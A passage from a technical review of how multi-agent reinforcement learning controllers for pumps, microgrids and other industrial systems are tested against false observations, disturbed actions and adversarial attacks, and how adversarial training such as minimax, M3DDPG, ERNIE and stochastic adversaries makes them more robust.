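Li and colleagues tested whether the teams that did best with false observations also tended to do best with disturbed actions, by correlating the scores for every pair of disturbances. For both robustness and resilience, correlations between observation, action and environment disturbances were significantly lower than those within one category (p < 0.001). They also found that results for disturbances of one agent were a poor guide to results for disturbances of all agents, and vice versa, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker (p < 0.05).

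The paper calls these kinds of disturbance "uncorrelated", but its tests show only a significantly lower correlation, which can still be above zero. A good result in one test may therefore be slightly encouraging about another, but it can't replace the other test. The paper also cites earlier methods that protected agents against one kind of disturbance but not another. One trained agents to withstand disturbed actions, but false observations could still mislead them. Another trained agents against small disturbances of the whole team, but they failed when one agent had a large disturbance.

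Teams that performed well without disturbances also tended to perform well under mild ones, but the more a disturbance lowered performance, the weaker this link became. An engineer who expects only slight gauge noise may therefore get good results by improving ordinary performance. For a failed gauge or a hostile controller, the team needs separate tests and probably separate protection.

No algorithm was clearly the most robust overall. MADDPG was more robust to disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to false observations. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to the random noise it adds to its own actions throughout training. MAPPO and HAPPO act less randomly by the end of training, so they train less on actions that go wrong. This suggests that MADDPG might be a good first choice for a plant with reliable gauges but unreliable valves, though the choice of algorithm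 may matter less than its settings. In nine of the 18 tasks, changing a single setting had a greater effect than changing the algorithm.

### What the settings changed

Li and colleagues looked for the best combination of settings for each task and reported average gains of 52.60% in undisturbed cooperation, 34.78% in robustness and 60.34% in resilience. These percentages are gains in score, not failure rates. For individual settings, they measured gains relative to the difference between the scores of an untrained team and a team with default settings, and they apparently did the same here. If an untrained team scores −200 and the default team −100, a gain of 50% means a score of −50. When the default team is barely better than an untrained one, a modest improvement can produce a huge percentage, so the researchers capped extreme values before averaging.

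They also tested which settings helped on their own, and used a regression to estimate which still helped in combination. The two analyses don't always agree:

| Setting | On its own | In combination or elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the best version saved during training | Helped | Still helped |
| Faster learning for the critic than for the actor | Helped | Still helped |
| Leaky ReLU | Helped | Slightly negative |
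| GAE switched off | Helped | Negative; GAE also helped on simulated robot joints |
| PopArt switched off | Helped | Still helped, but PopArt was useful on simulated robot joints |
| One network shared by all agents | Hurt on average | Helped when the agents were alike |
| More exploration | Helped MAPPO and HAPPO | Depended on the task for MADDPG |
| Smaller discount factor | Mixed | Helped in tasks with short episodes |

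The clearest advice is to have the critic learn faster than the actor, so that its value estimates can keep up with the changing policy. Both learning rates were 0.0005 by default, and raising the critic's to 0.005 also helped when combined with other changes.

Inside a neural network, the ReLU function turns every negative input into zero, while Leaky ReLU lets a small part of it through. With ReLU, some units can stay at zero during training and then suddenly become active when a disturbance produces unfamiliar inputs, which the researchers offer as an explanation for Leaky ReLU's better results. Their summary recommends Leaky ReLU, but the regression gave it a small negative effect in combination, so it is worth testing whether it helps.

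GAE (generalized advantage estimation) combines the critic's estimates over many steps to judge whether an action was better than expected, and PopArt rescales the values that the critic learns. Both are standard, and the advice to switch them off doesn't always hold. On a simulated four-legged robot, switching GAE off lowered the reward from 12,256 to 8,253, and switching PopArt off lowered it to 8,716.

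Sharing one network saves training time, but it also gives every agent the same weaknesses. Whether separate networks helped depended on how similar the agents' jobs were. They raised the four-legged robot's reward to 17,261 but lowered the reward on a StarCraft map with three identical marines from 18.62 to 11.58. Two identical pumps on the same pipe might do well with a shared network, but a pump and a valve probably need separate ones.

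### Were the settings tested on new cases?

The researchers picked the best combination of settings for each task by its total score for cooperation, robustness and resilience, and then reported the gains in those same scores. The paper describes no separate test set for the chosen combinations. Selecting and reporting on the same scores makes the gains look larger than they would be on new cases. Suppose ten versions of a team are equally good, but chance shifts each measured score by about 5 points (one standard deviation). The highest of the ten scores will be nearly 8 points too high on average. Averaging over seeds and disturbances reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

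The same problem affects what the paper calls "early stopping", in which training runs to the end but the software saves the version with the highest total score along the way. On average, saving that version raised robustness by 13.62%, and cooperation and resilience by less than 3% each. Some gain is guaranteed because the software can also choose the final version. The practice is still sensible if the tester retests the saved version in new runs.

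The researchers also applied the chosen settings to ERNIE, a separate method for training robust teams, and found average gains of 89.43% in cooperation, 65.83% in robustness and 82.96% in resilience. The settings therefore helped a method that wasn't used to choose them. This is only a partial check, because the comparison doesn't appear to have used new tasks or new kinds of disturbance, which would matter most to an engineer with a different plant.

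For the pumps, the engineer could tune the settings with one group of disturbances and keep another for the final test. If the tuning uses constant gauge errors and 5% pump wear, the final test could use slowly drifting errors and 10% wear. The engineer should also retrain the chosen version with new random seeds to find out whether the settings work in general or one training run was lucky.

### How many runs are enough?

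Each result in Zhou and Liu's StarCraft tests came from 32 runs. A team that wins 29 of 32 games has a measured win rate of about 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate is 75% to 98%. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) recommends reporting such intervals, calculated from independent runs. It also recommends testing the best policy with ten times as many runs as each evaluation during training, so 32 runs per evaluation would mean 320 in the final test.

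A test with no failures also leaves a lot of room for doubt. If each run fails with probability $p$, all $n$ runs succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one at which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 32 runs, this gives 8.9%. To show that the rate is no higher than 1%, the tester needs 299 runs without a failure.

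| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If one run fails, the tester needs 473 runs in total for the same 1% limit. Repeating the test until 299 runs in a row succeed would not be valid, because even a poor team would eventually do that by chance.

Even a 1% failure rate may be far too high for a plant. If each run represents an hour of operation, it means about seven failures a month. The runs also have to be independent. If the simulator and the policies contain no randomness, 299 runs from the same starting state will be identical and provide no more evidence than one run.

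Whether there are 32 or 299 clean runs, they estimate how often the team fails under conditions like those in the test. They don't put a limit on the worst case, because a harmful combination may be extremely rare among random disturbances. For example, 299 random runs have about a 0.03% chance of including the once-in-a-million pattern of gauge errors described earlier.

Taking the worst result from a random sample doesn't solve this either. With Li and colleagues' 50 random combinations, up to 5.8% of all possible combinations could be worse than the worst one tested, again at 95% confidence, and the tester can't tell from the sample how much worse. A search finds such cases more often, but the tester should still report its result only as the "worst case found", along with the search method and how much computing it used.

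### Failures without any disturbance

The undisturbed baseline can also miss rare failures if its starting states are random. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) presents DisQ, a method that searches for starting states from which a team performs badly even though every sensor and actuator works correctly. DisQ compares what the agents expect to happen.

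Agents that share a reward should roughly agree on how well a run will go. Each agent's expectation is its highest Q-value, the reward it predicts if it takes its best action. For two agents, the gap in state $s$ is

$$D(s) = \left|\max_{a} Q_1(o_1,a) - \max_{a} Q_2(o_2,a)\right|,$$

and for larger teams the method adds up the gaps between all pairs. If pump 1's controller expects a total reward of −40 and pump 2's expects −95, the gap is 55. At least one of them must be badly wrong, and the two may be about to act on incompatible expectations.

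The tester first measures the gap at the start of 25 ordinary runs and sets a threshold that the gap exceeds in about one starting state in ten. DisQ then calculates the gap for each new starting state and runs the simulation only if the gap is above the threshold. This saves time, because calculating the gap needs only one pass through each agent's network. The starting states can come from random sampling or from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the states that led to the lowest rewards.

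Gross and colleagues tested teams on small games. In one, agents have to spread out over several landmarks without colliding. In another, a "speaker" that can't move has to guide a "listener" to the right landmark. Some teams shared one network, and in others each agent had its own. A run counted as a failure if its reward was in roughly the lowest 5% of ordinary random runs, so random testing has a failure rate of about 5% by definition. Four of the 16 comparisons show how much the results varied:

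| Team | Random | Random + DisQ | Genetic | Genetic + DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener, separate networks | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Four agents and landmarks, shared network | 5.0% | 7.0% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| Three agents and landmarks, shared network | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Knight and wizard against zombies, shared network | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

For the speaker and listener, DisQ with the genetic algorithm needed about four runs to find each failure, compared with 20 for random testing and nine for the genetic algorithm alone. But with three agents and a shared network, DisQ discarded many of the states that would have led to failures. In the zombie game, none of the methods made much difference, and the starting positions explained only 0.4% of the variation in reward. In the version of the game with a shared network, 85% of the failures never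 showed a large gap.

DisQ also depends on well-trained value estimates. In teams with a shared network that were only partway through training, random testing with DisQ sometimes found fewer failures than random testing alone. In teams with separate networks, a test of the starting state would miss many gaps because they appeared later. With two agents and two landmarks, 22% of failures had a large gap at the start and another 60% developed one later.

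A low reward can result from one agent acting badly rather than from poor coordination. Gross and colleagues checked for poor coordination by counting collisions in the game with two landmarks. With separate networks, collisions occurred in 48% of the failures and 22% of the other runs. With a shared network, the difference was smaller, 22% against 16%. Poor coordination therefore probably contributed to many of the failures, but not all.

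The method needs a separate value estimate from each agent, so it doesn't work directly with MAPPO or MADDPG. A gap may also be harmless if one agent has information that the other lacks, as the speaker does at the start of its game. But if the pump controllers were trained by Q-learning, the engineer could use the gap to choose starting states for the baseline and recovery tests. With little computation, the engineer could check thousands of possible restarts after a power cut, with different pressures and pump speeds, and then simulate those on which the two controllers disagree most. The engineer should still simulate some of the others, because both controllers can be wrong even when they agree.

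## What tests on industrial tasks have found

Tests on simulated industrial equipment are more relevant to engineers than StarCraft battles, which are convenient for comparing search methods but have no voltage limits, slow valves or protective relays. Some of the most informative tests use electricity networks, where each generator or inverter can have its own agent and physical laws link them all.

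### Critical agents with continuous actions

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models in Continuous Action Space*, extended critical-agent testing to actions such as motor speeds. They mention Industry 5.0 as one of the fields that already use multiagent deep reinforcement learning. The 2023 method could number an agent's actions and search through the numbers, but a pump speed anywhere between 0 and 100% has no such list. The newer method therefore adds gradient information to the evolutionary search and the SARSA estimate. (Wu and colleagues describe what appears to be the same method under the name AMCA.)

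The researchers attacked teams of agents trained with two algorithms in three environments, two of them related to industry. According to the abstract, their method disturbed the teams more than existing methods, which always attack the same agents. The abstract doesn't name the environments or give any figures.

This result suggests that tests should vary which controller they disturb. It doesn't show how fragile the industrial teams were, because even the strongest of several attacks may be weak, as it was in the SAJA tests on simulated chases.

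### Four generators in a microgrid

A microgrid is a small electricity network that can operate without the main grid. When its load changes, primary control inside each generator responds immediately but lets the voltage and frequency drift slightly. Secondary control then restores them by adjusting the generators' reference values.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control* (2023), Shereen, Kazari and Dán tested teams of learned secondary controllers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They described the work as the first study of false-data attacks on such teams. Their simulated microgrid had four generators, two loads and a nominal voltage of 380 V. Each agent received its own generator's voltage and frequency from the current and previous time steps and set that generator's voltage reference. A conventional controller handled the frequency.

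With $v_i$ as the voltage at generator $i$ divided by 380 V, each agent's reward was

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 0.05 - |1 - v_i| & \text{if the voltage is within 5\% of nominal} \\ -|1 - v_i| & \text{if it is between 5\% and 20\% off} \\ -20 & \text{if it is further off.} \end{cases}$$

The reward was 0.03 for a voltage 2% too high, −0.10 for one 10% too high, and −20 for one 25% too high. The attacker was trained with a reward equal to the negative of the agents' total reward. It could change every voltage reading by up to 38 V (10% of nominal) and every frequency reading by up to 0.6 Hz.

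The researchers trained one team with PPO, the single-agent algorithm on which MAPPO builds, and another with A2C, a different actor-critic method. They compared these teams with two conventional controllers. One used local readings and those from neighbouring generators. The other was a hardened version that discards neighbours' extreme readings, but the network was so small that it could use only local readings. The paper calls both conventional controllers MPC, but the formula it prints is a fixed correction rule that doesn't plan ahead, so the comparison provides little evidence about model predictive control of the kind described earlier.

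The researchers also tried each attack on the controllers for which they hadn't trained it. The figures below are the largest voltage deviations, averaged over generators and runs:

| Attack trained against | Conventional, with neighbours' readings | Conventional, local readings | PPO team | A2C team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, with neighbours' readings | 16.6% | 13.3% | 6.6% | 8.9% |
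| Conventional, local readings | 16.9% | 13.3% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| PPO team | 14.3% | 10.5% | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| A2C team | 14.4% | 11.4% | 5.6% | 6.8% |

The learned teams did better than both conventional controllers under every attack. The fairest comparison is with the conventional controller that used local readings, because the learned agents also had no readings from their neighbours. Under the worst attack found for each, voltage was off by 13.3% with that controller and by 6.6% with the PPO team.

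However, an attack trained against a conventional controller disrupted the PPO team more than the attack trained against the team itself. It moved the voltage by an average of 6.6%, or 25 V, compared with 4.8%, or 18 V. The smaller deviation is just inside the 5% band that the reward favours, so a tester who used 5% as the pass mark and ran only the attack trained against the team would have passed a team that should have failed.

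Shereen and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the learned controllers' responses, which makes it harder for an adversary to learn which attacks work. If so, the PPO team appeared more robust than it was because the search for attacks was weak. Some attacks are therefore worth training on a simpler, smoother controller and then trying on the learned team.

The learned teams may also have done well because they respond weakly to all readings, including false ones. The conventional rule keeps correcting until the measured voltage is right, so if a gauge reads 10% too high, the true voltage ends up about 10% too low. A controller that ignored its gauge would avoid this error but could not correct the voltage when the load changed. The loads in these tests varied by up to 20% between runs and 5% within a run, which is a fairly gentle test of whether the teams could correct real changes.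 Before choosing the learned controllers, an engineer would want to see how all four respond to a larger change in load, such as a big motor starting up.

The study also included random errors, which harmed the conventional controller with neighbours' readings more than the learned attacks harmed the learned teams. But each random error was between zero and the maximum, so unlike ordinary noise, the errors always raised the reading. They raised voltage readings by 19 V on average, and averaging doesn't remove such an offset.

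In nearly every case, attacking two generators did almost as much harm as attacking all four, so a plant that protects half its gauges can't assume it has halved the possible damage. The deviation grew roughly in a straight line as the permitted voltage error increased, with no sudden collapse, although this may not hold on a larger network.

Despite this result, Dán (2025), of the KTH group, argues for protecting learned teams with several layers of defence, including detection while the system runs. The talk, *From Pixels to Policies*, is about securing multiagent systems and uses the same microgrid as an example.

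### Instability and errors in a common direction

Taher and Sarwat (2026) reported a worse outcome in a later microgrid study, *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids*. They simulated a network with six inverter-connected energy sources and 14 buses, the points where lines, loads and generators meet. Their cooperative actor-critic agents worked well under normal conditions, but false measurements and changes to the voltage references that the agents sent to the inverters each disrupted coordination and led to instability.

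The two microgrid studies don't necessarily conflict. Shereen and colleagues asked whether learned controllers were more vulnerable than conventional ones, while Taher and Sarwat's abstract includes no such comparison and doesn't give the size of the attacks. The designs also differ. Taher and Sarwat stress the risks of shared measurements and communication, whereas the KTH agents used only local readings. Sharing information may help agents coordinate, but it also creates more ways for a false reading to spread.

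An attack that changes a voltage reference takes effect after the agent has chosen its action, so even a perfectly robust policy can't prevent the first wrong command from reaching the inverter. The other agents can only compensate afterwards. Wu and colleagues point out that attacks on actions can often bypass defences that examine an agent's observations. In a plant, an independent check on the command, such as a limit on how fast a reference may change, would be more useful.

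*Enhancing Cyber Resilience of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same weak point in three connected microgrids that share a 123-bus test network. Each microgrid has its own inverter, and an adversary tampers with the inverters' reference signals. Mukherjee, Hossain and colleagues (2023) also design controllers for connected microgrids under attack. Both works use federated learning, which lets several owners train controllers together without pooling all their data. Both mainly aim to train resilient controllers, so they are less useful for judging how an ordinary team of controllers fails.

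Agents can decide how much power various devices supply or absorb on a distribution network, which carries electricity from the main grid to customers. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Tan and colleagues, accepted May 2026) tests two attacks on a team of such agents. One makes a single agent depart as far as possible from its normal action, and the other pushes all agents' actions in the same direction.

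The second attack exploits the effect described earlier, in which small errors in the same direction add up. An alarm that monitors each device separately might miss this attack, because no single action has to look unusual.

Dai and colleagues report that even small disturbances significantly increased power losses and pushed the voltage above its limit, and that their attack did more harm than random noise or the fast gradient sign method. The abstract doesn't state how small the disturbances were. The result supports testing any team of agents that jointly supplies a total against errors that all go in the same direction, but engineers can't use it to determine how accurate the gauges must be.

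### When reward and safety disagree

Some of the most useful evidence on voltage control comes from a single-agent test in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026), where one learned controller regulates voltage on a simulated 123-bus network. The controller uses a double deep Q-network (DDQN), a version of Q-learning that reduces overestimated values. The attacks changed its voltage measurements by up to 0.1, using either one gradient step (FGSM) or several smaller ones (PGD).

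FGSM lowered the average reward more, but PGD caused substantially more voltage violations. With FGSM, more than 92% of the false measurements were at the maximum permitted error. The study suggests that PGD's errors were better matched to the agent's value estimates and so led it to take worse actions over time.

FGSM lowered the reward more than PGD did, but PGD was more dangerous to the network. Lost reward can be a misleading measure of danger whenever the reward combines several goals. For example, one run might lose 50 points through higher power losses without breaking a limit, while another loses 30 points and breaks the voltage limit ten times. The first run has the lower reward, but the second could damage equipment. A robustness test should therefore count violations separately, and a search for the worst case should target violations directly.

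The lesson about scoring also applies to teams, but the study can't show how one agent's mistake affects others. *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* has the same limitation because it tests a single deep Q-network, which controls the voltage and frequency of a whole microgrid. It covers a wider range of threats: false data, hidden backdoors, spoofing and corrupted rewards.

### Demand response with one battery

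In demand response, consumers shift their electricity use to suit the grid, for example by charging a battery at night and using it during the evening peak. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) studies attacks on reinforcement learning controllers for demand response in CityLearn, a simulator of groups of buildings. It presents a method intended to increase the effect of false observations without making them much larger, and examines whether they would be easy to detect. It measures effects that matter to a grid operator, such as peak consumption and abrupt changes in demand.

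The simulated district could have up to five homes with batteries, but the attacked agent controlled only one battery because the leading white-box attack methods required an agent with a one-dimensional action. The results are therefore for a single agent, although CityLearn can also simulate teams.

Single-agent tests leave out the most serious case for demand response. One home charging a 5 kW battery at the wrong time has little effect on the grid, but a shared false price signal that makes 1,000 homes do so at once raises demand by 5 MW. Only a multiagent test can show whether learned agents would all charge together or would detect the growing load and charge less.

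### The control results compared

| Study | Simulated plant | Controllers | Disturbance | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Three environments, two industry-related | Teams trained with two algorithms | False observations for changing critical agents; size not in abstract | More harm than existing methods; no figures in abstract |
| Shereen and colleagues | Microgrid, 380 V | Four agents, PPO | Up to 38 V and 0.6 Hz, all agents | Voltage up to 6.6% off on average |
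| Shereen and colleagues | The same | Four agents, A2C | The same | Voltage up to 8.9% off on average |
| Taher and Sarwat | 14-bus microgrid, six energy sources | Cooperative actor-critic team | False measurements or altered voltage references; size not in abstract | Instability |
| Dai and colleagues | Distribution network | Team of agents | False inputs to one agent or all; size not in abstract | Higher power losses, voltage above limit |
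| *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* | 123-bus network | **One agent**, DDQN | Voltage measurements wrong by up to 0.1 | FGSM cost more reward; PGD caused more violations |

The results in the table aren't comparable enough to rank the algorithms, because the plants, attacks and measures all differ. The last column mixes voltages, rewards and violations. A deviation of 6.6% in one microgrid doesn't show that PPO is safer than the actor-critic team that became unstable in another.

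### Learning agents as network guards

Multiagent learning can also defend an industrial network. *Hierarchical Adversarially-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Alqithami, 2025) presents HAMARL, a system in which eight agents each guard one section of a simulated factory. Each section has a programmable logic controller (PLC), and the factory has 64 sensors in all. Each agent receives sensor readings and network statistics, and can do nothing, raise an alert, quarantine its section or install a software patch. A coordinator can isolate part of the network or restart a machine. A separate learning agent attacks the factory by scanning the network, spreading through it, flooding it with traffic or tampering with data.

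Averaged over the three random seeds in the paper, the results were:

| Measure | Rule-based detection | Agents without a coordinator | HAMARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected (recall) | 48% | 70% | 70% |
| Alerts that were correct (precision) | 51% | 93% | 93% |
| False alarm rate | 50% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Average time to detection (unit not given) | 99 | 500 | 500 |

In the paper's own results, HAMARL performed about as well as the agents without a coordinator, and both took about five times as long as the rule-based system to detect an attack. These results don't support the abstract's claims that HAMARL substantially outperforms ordinary multiagent learning and shortens response times. The measured recall was 70%, although the text mentions detection rates above 90%.

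Both learned systems were much more accurate than the rules, but the rules were a very weak baseline, right about half the time, which is no better than chance. A detector that raises alarms so freely will catch some attacks early by luck, so its speed is weak evidence that it works well. A comparison with a well-tuned commercial detector would be more informative.

If HAMARL checked each of eight healthy sections once a minute and its false alarm rate applied to each check, it would raise about 32 false alarms an hour. False alarms matter more when the defender can act on them, because an unnecessary quarantine could cut a pump controller off from its supervisor instead of just wasting an operator's time. Alqithami therefore includes safety checks for drastic actions such as quarantining every section. None of these results show whether a team that controls pumps or valves can withstand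 false readings.

### From the simulator to the plant

The microgrid and factory results come from simulations, which simplify the equipment. Shereen and colleagues treat each inverter as a perfect power source and leave out the rapid switching inside it. Their runs last 1.2 seconds, long enough for the voltage to settle but far too short to show a slowly drifting gauge or an operator's response. New measurements arrive every 5 milliseconds, so a real controller whose measurements were 20 milliseconds late would act on a reading four steps old.

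A hardware-in-the-loop test can reveal such problems before installation. It connects the real control computer to a simulated plant that runs in real time, so computing delays and network faults affect the result. The test can't reproduce plant faults that the simulation leaves out, such as a sticking valve.

Real plants also have alarms and interlocks, which simulations may leave out. A real generator normally disconnects if its voltage strays too far for too long, which can limit the damage from an attack. But when one of four generators disconnects, the other three have to carry its load, and this could push them past their limits as well. A simulation without protection can therefore overstate the damage to one machine and fail to show a shutdown of the whole microgrid.

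A simulator can also understate the harm that errors would cause. *CityLearn* (2020) overrides the agents' actions when necessary, so that buildings always get the heating and cooling they need. If a false reading makes an agent try to empty a hot-water tank before a cold morning, the override keeps the building heated, though the error may raise the electricity bill. This result applies to a real building only if that building has an equally dependable override.

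The attack in the KTH tests could change a voltage reading by up to 38 V on a 380 V network. A meter accurate to 0.5% would be off by at most 1.9 V, a twentieth of that. The KTH results therefore concern a serious fault or an intruder, rather than ordinary measurement error. The limit of 0.1 used for the single-agent voltage controller would also mean 10% if the measurements are fractions of the nominal voltage, but not if the software had rescaled them.

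Some tests use error limits that have no obvious physical meaning. In Andam and colleagues' simulated warehouse, the robots' readings were wrong by up to 0.15. If a reading is 0 for an empty square and 1 for an occupied one, no ordinary sensor would report 0.15. A more realistic fault would turn a 0 into a 1, so that a robot stops for an obstacle that isn't there, or a 1 into a 0, so that it drives into a shelf. Warehouse tests should include these errors directly, along with lost position signals and robots that stop in a narrow aisle.

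Voltage results from electricity networks are also a poor guide to other industries. Voltage responds within milliseconds, but a distillation column can take hours to settle, so a false temperature reading may spoil a lot of product before anyone notices. In production scheduling, a machine that wrongly reports itself as free may be assigned jobs it can't start, which can delay later orders.

The findings that transfer best to the two pumps are about how to test. The engineer should try attacks trained on other controllers and attacks that push both pumps in the same direction, and should count pressure violations separately from lost reward. The engineer has to measure the size of the effect in the pumps' own simulator, and then on the real equipment with its interlocks active.

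## Training controllers to withstand disturbances

Once a test reveals a harmful disturbance, the engineer can include it in training. If the two pump controllers fail when a gauge misreads by 0.2 bar, the engineer can retrain them in a simulator that produces such errors. In *adversarial training*, a search method chooses disturbances to make the team fail. The team usually becomes more robust to the disturbances it trained with, but not always to others.

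### The minimax objective

Most of these methods start from the same objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\chi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the team's joint policy, and $\chi$ is the adversary, a rule that chooses disturbances within the budget. The minimum is the worst-case search described earlier, and the maximum selects the team whose worst result is best. Suppose two versions of the pump team have these scores:

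| | No disturbance | Gauges read high | Gauges read low | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Team A** | 100 | 50 | 98 | 82.7 | 50 |
| **Team B** | 85 | 75 | 80 | 80 | 75 |

Team A is better on average and without a disturbance, but the minimax objective prefers Team B.

In practice, the algorithm alternates between training the adversary against the current team and training the team against the current adversary. Neither step finds the exact optimum, so the adversary can be too weak, and a team trained against it may only seem robust. As the team adapts to the latest disturbances, it may also get worse at handling earlier ones.

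The adversary can change the plant instead of the readings. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2025) studies training that optimizes the worst result over a prescribed set of changes in the dynamics. For the pumps, the set could include every loss of capacity up to 10%. Defining such a set is still an open problem, according to the paper.

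### Why there may be no best robust team

If every agent observes the full state correctly, one joint policy gives the best possible result from every starting state. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that such a policy may not exist once an adversary can falsify what the agents observe. Their counterexample has two agents, two states and two actions:

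| | Both agents choose the same action | They choose different actions |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | Reward 1, move to state 2 | Reward 0, stay in state 1 |
| **State 2** | Reward 0, move to state 1 | Reward 1, stay in state 2 |

The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to a discounted return of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. With correct observations, the agents can achieve this from either state by choosing the same action in state 1 and different actions in state 2. But if the adversary reports each state as the other, agents following this policy choose the wrong joint action every time and earn nothing.

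The agents can protect themselves by ignoring the reported state, and there are several ways to do that:

| Policy | Worst-case value from state 1 | Worst-case value from state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the reported state | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose different actions | 0 | 100 |
| Always choose the same action | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 |

The adversary can make state 2 look like state 1, so to guarantee 100 from state 2, the agents must choose different actions whichever state is reported. But if they start in state 1, they then never leave it and earn nothing, so no policy is best from both states. Han and colleagues also show that there may be no robust Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

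They therefore propose a different goal, which is to maximize the worst-case value averaged over the starting states:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{s_0} \Pr(s_0)\, \min_{\chi} V_{\pi,\chi}(s_0)$$

Here $V_{\pi,\chi}(s_0)$ is the expected discounted reward from starting state $s_0$. A policy that achieves this maximum always exists if the numbers of states and actions are finite. If 80% of runs start in state 2, always choosing different actions scores 80, compared with 50 for choosing at random. If only 20% start there, always choosing different actions scores 20, which is worse than choosing at random.

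The engineer must therefore decide how much each starting state matters. If only one training run in 10,000 starts with both pumps stopped, the objective gives restarts almost no weight, even though a failed restart could be costly. The counterexample is extreme because its adversary can make any state look like another. An error of 0.05 bar couldn't make a stopped pump look like one at full speed, so the conflict between starting states should be milder at a real plant.

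### M3DDPG: assuming that teammates act badly

M3DDPG, published in 2019, adds a minimax step to MADDPG. It trains each agent as if all the others were adversaries. Finding their worst possible actions at every step would take too long, so the algorithm shifts each teammate's action slightly in the direction that lowers the agent's own value estimate. For agent $i$, the critic's training target becomes

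$$r_i + \gamma\, Q_i\big(s',\, a'_i,\, a'_j - \alpha \nabla_{a_j} Q_i \ \text{for every } j \ne i\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. Suppose pump 2 is about to run at 60% speed, pump 1's critic rates the outcome at −10, and the rating would rise by 2 for each extra percentage point of pump 2's speed. With $\alpha$ = 1, the algorithm replaces 60% with 58%, and the estimate falls to about −14. Pump 1's controller then learns to do well even when pump 2 delivers a little less than expected.

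This prepares an agent for bad actions by its teammates but not for false readings, and Han and colleagues' tests show the difference. In one of their games, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Method | No disturbance | Random errors in observations | Errors from a trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −389 | −488 | −538 |
| M3DDPG | −391 | −479 | −516 |
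| MAPPO | −382 | −524 | −572 |
| RMA3C | Not in the main comparison | −390 | −401 |

M3DDPG was only slightly better than MADDPG when observations were wrong. RMA3C, Han and colleagues' own method, did much better. It gives every agent its own adversary, which falsifies that agent's observations during training. However, the adversaries in the last column came from RMA3C's training, so its agents had already trained against them. A new adversary trained against the finished RMA3C team would be a harder test.

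### ERNIE: penalizing abrupt changes

An agent can switch from "hold" to "raise" because of a tiny change in a reading. ERNIE, published in 2023, discourages this by adding a penalty to each agent's training objective. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give it as

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} D\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i + \delta),\ \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)\big),$$

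where $D$ measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ. The algorithm looks for the small error $\delta$ that changes the agent's behaviour most, and then adjusts the policy to make that change smaller.

Suppose an agent normally holds the speed with probability 0.8 and raises it with probability 0.2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice of $D$, gives a penalty of 0.58 if a small error changes these probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7, but only 0.007 if the error changes them to 0.75 and 0.25.

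The penalty doesn't depend on whether the change in behaviour would hurt the team, so the method needs fairly little computation. But a smooth policy may respond too weakly when the pressure really changes, which was also a concern with the learned microgrid controllers. The penalty doesn't cover disturbances larger than ε, such as a gauge reading that drops to zero.

### Wolfpack: disturbing the agents that help

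If one agent fails, its teammates may compensate. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains teams for when those teammates then have trouble too. According to Lee and colleagues, at least one of whom also worked on that paper, the method first disturbs one agent's actions, then those of other agents, such as the ones whose policies changed most in response. A learned model of the environment helps it choose when the disturbance would do the most harm.

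Suppose five pumps each supply 20 m³/h, and pump 3 drops to 10. Pumps 2 and 4 might each add 5 to keep the total at 100. If training also disturbs those two, the controllers for pumps 1 and 5 have to learn to make up the shortfall. A plant could need this if, for example, two pumps overheat after taking over a failed neighbour's load. With only two pumps, the method adds little, because only one other pump can compensate.

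### Training against a stochastic adversary

A team that always trains against the same harmful error may learn a response that works only for that error. If the adversary always makes gauge 1 read 0.2 bar too high, pump 1's controller could learn to subtract 0.2 bar from every reading. It would then fail when the gauge was correct or read too low.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary*, argue that existing methods often overfit to adversarial errors and that they make no use of prior information about the policy in training. They propose a stochastic adversary, which draws its disturbances from a probability distribution. In general, a bonus for randomness can keep such an adversary trying many harmful errors instead of settling on one.

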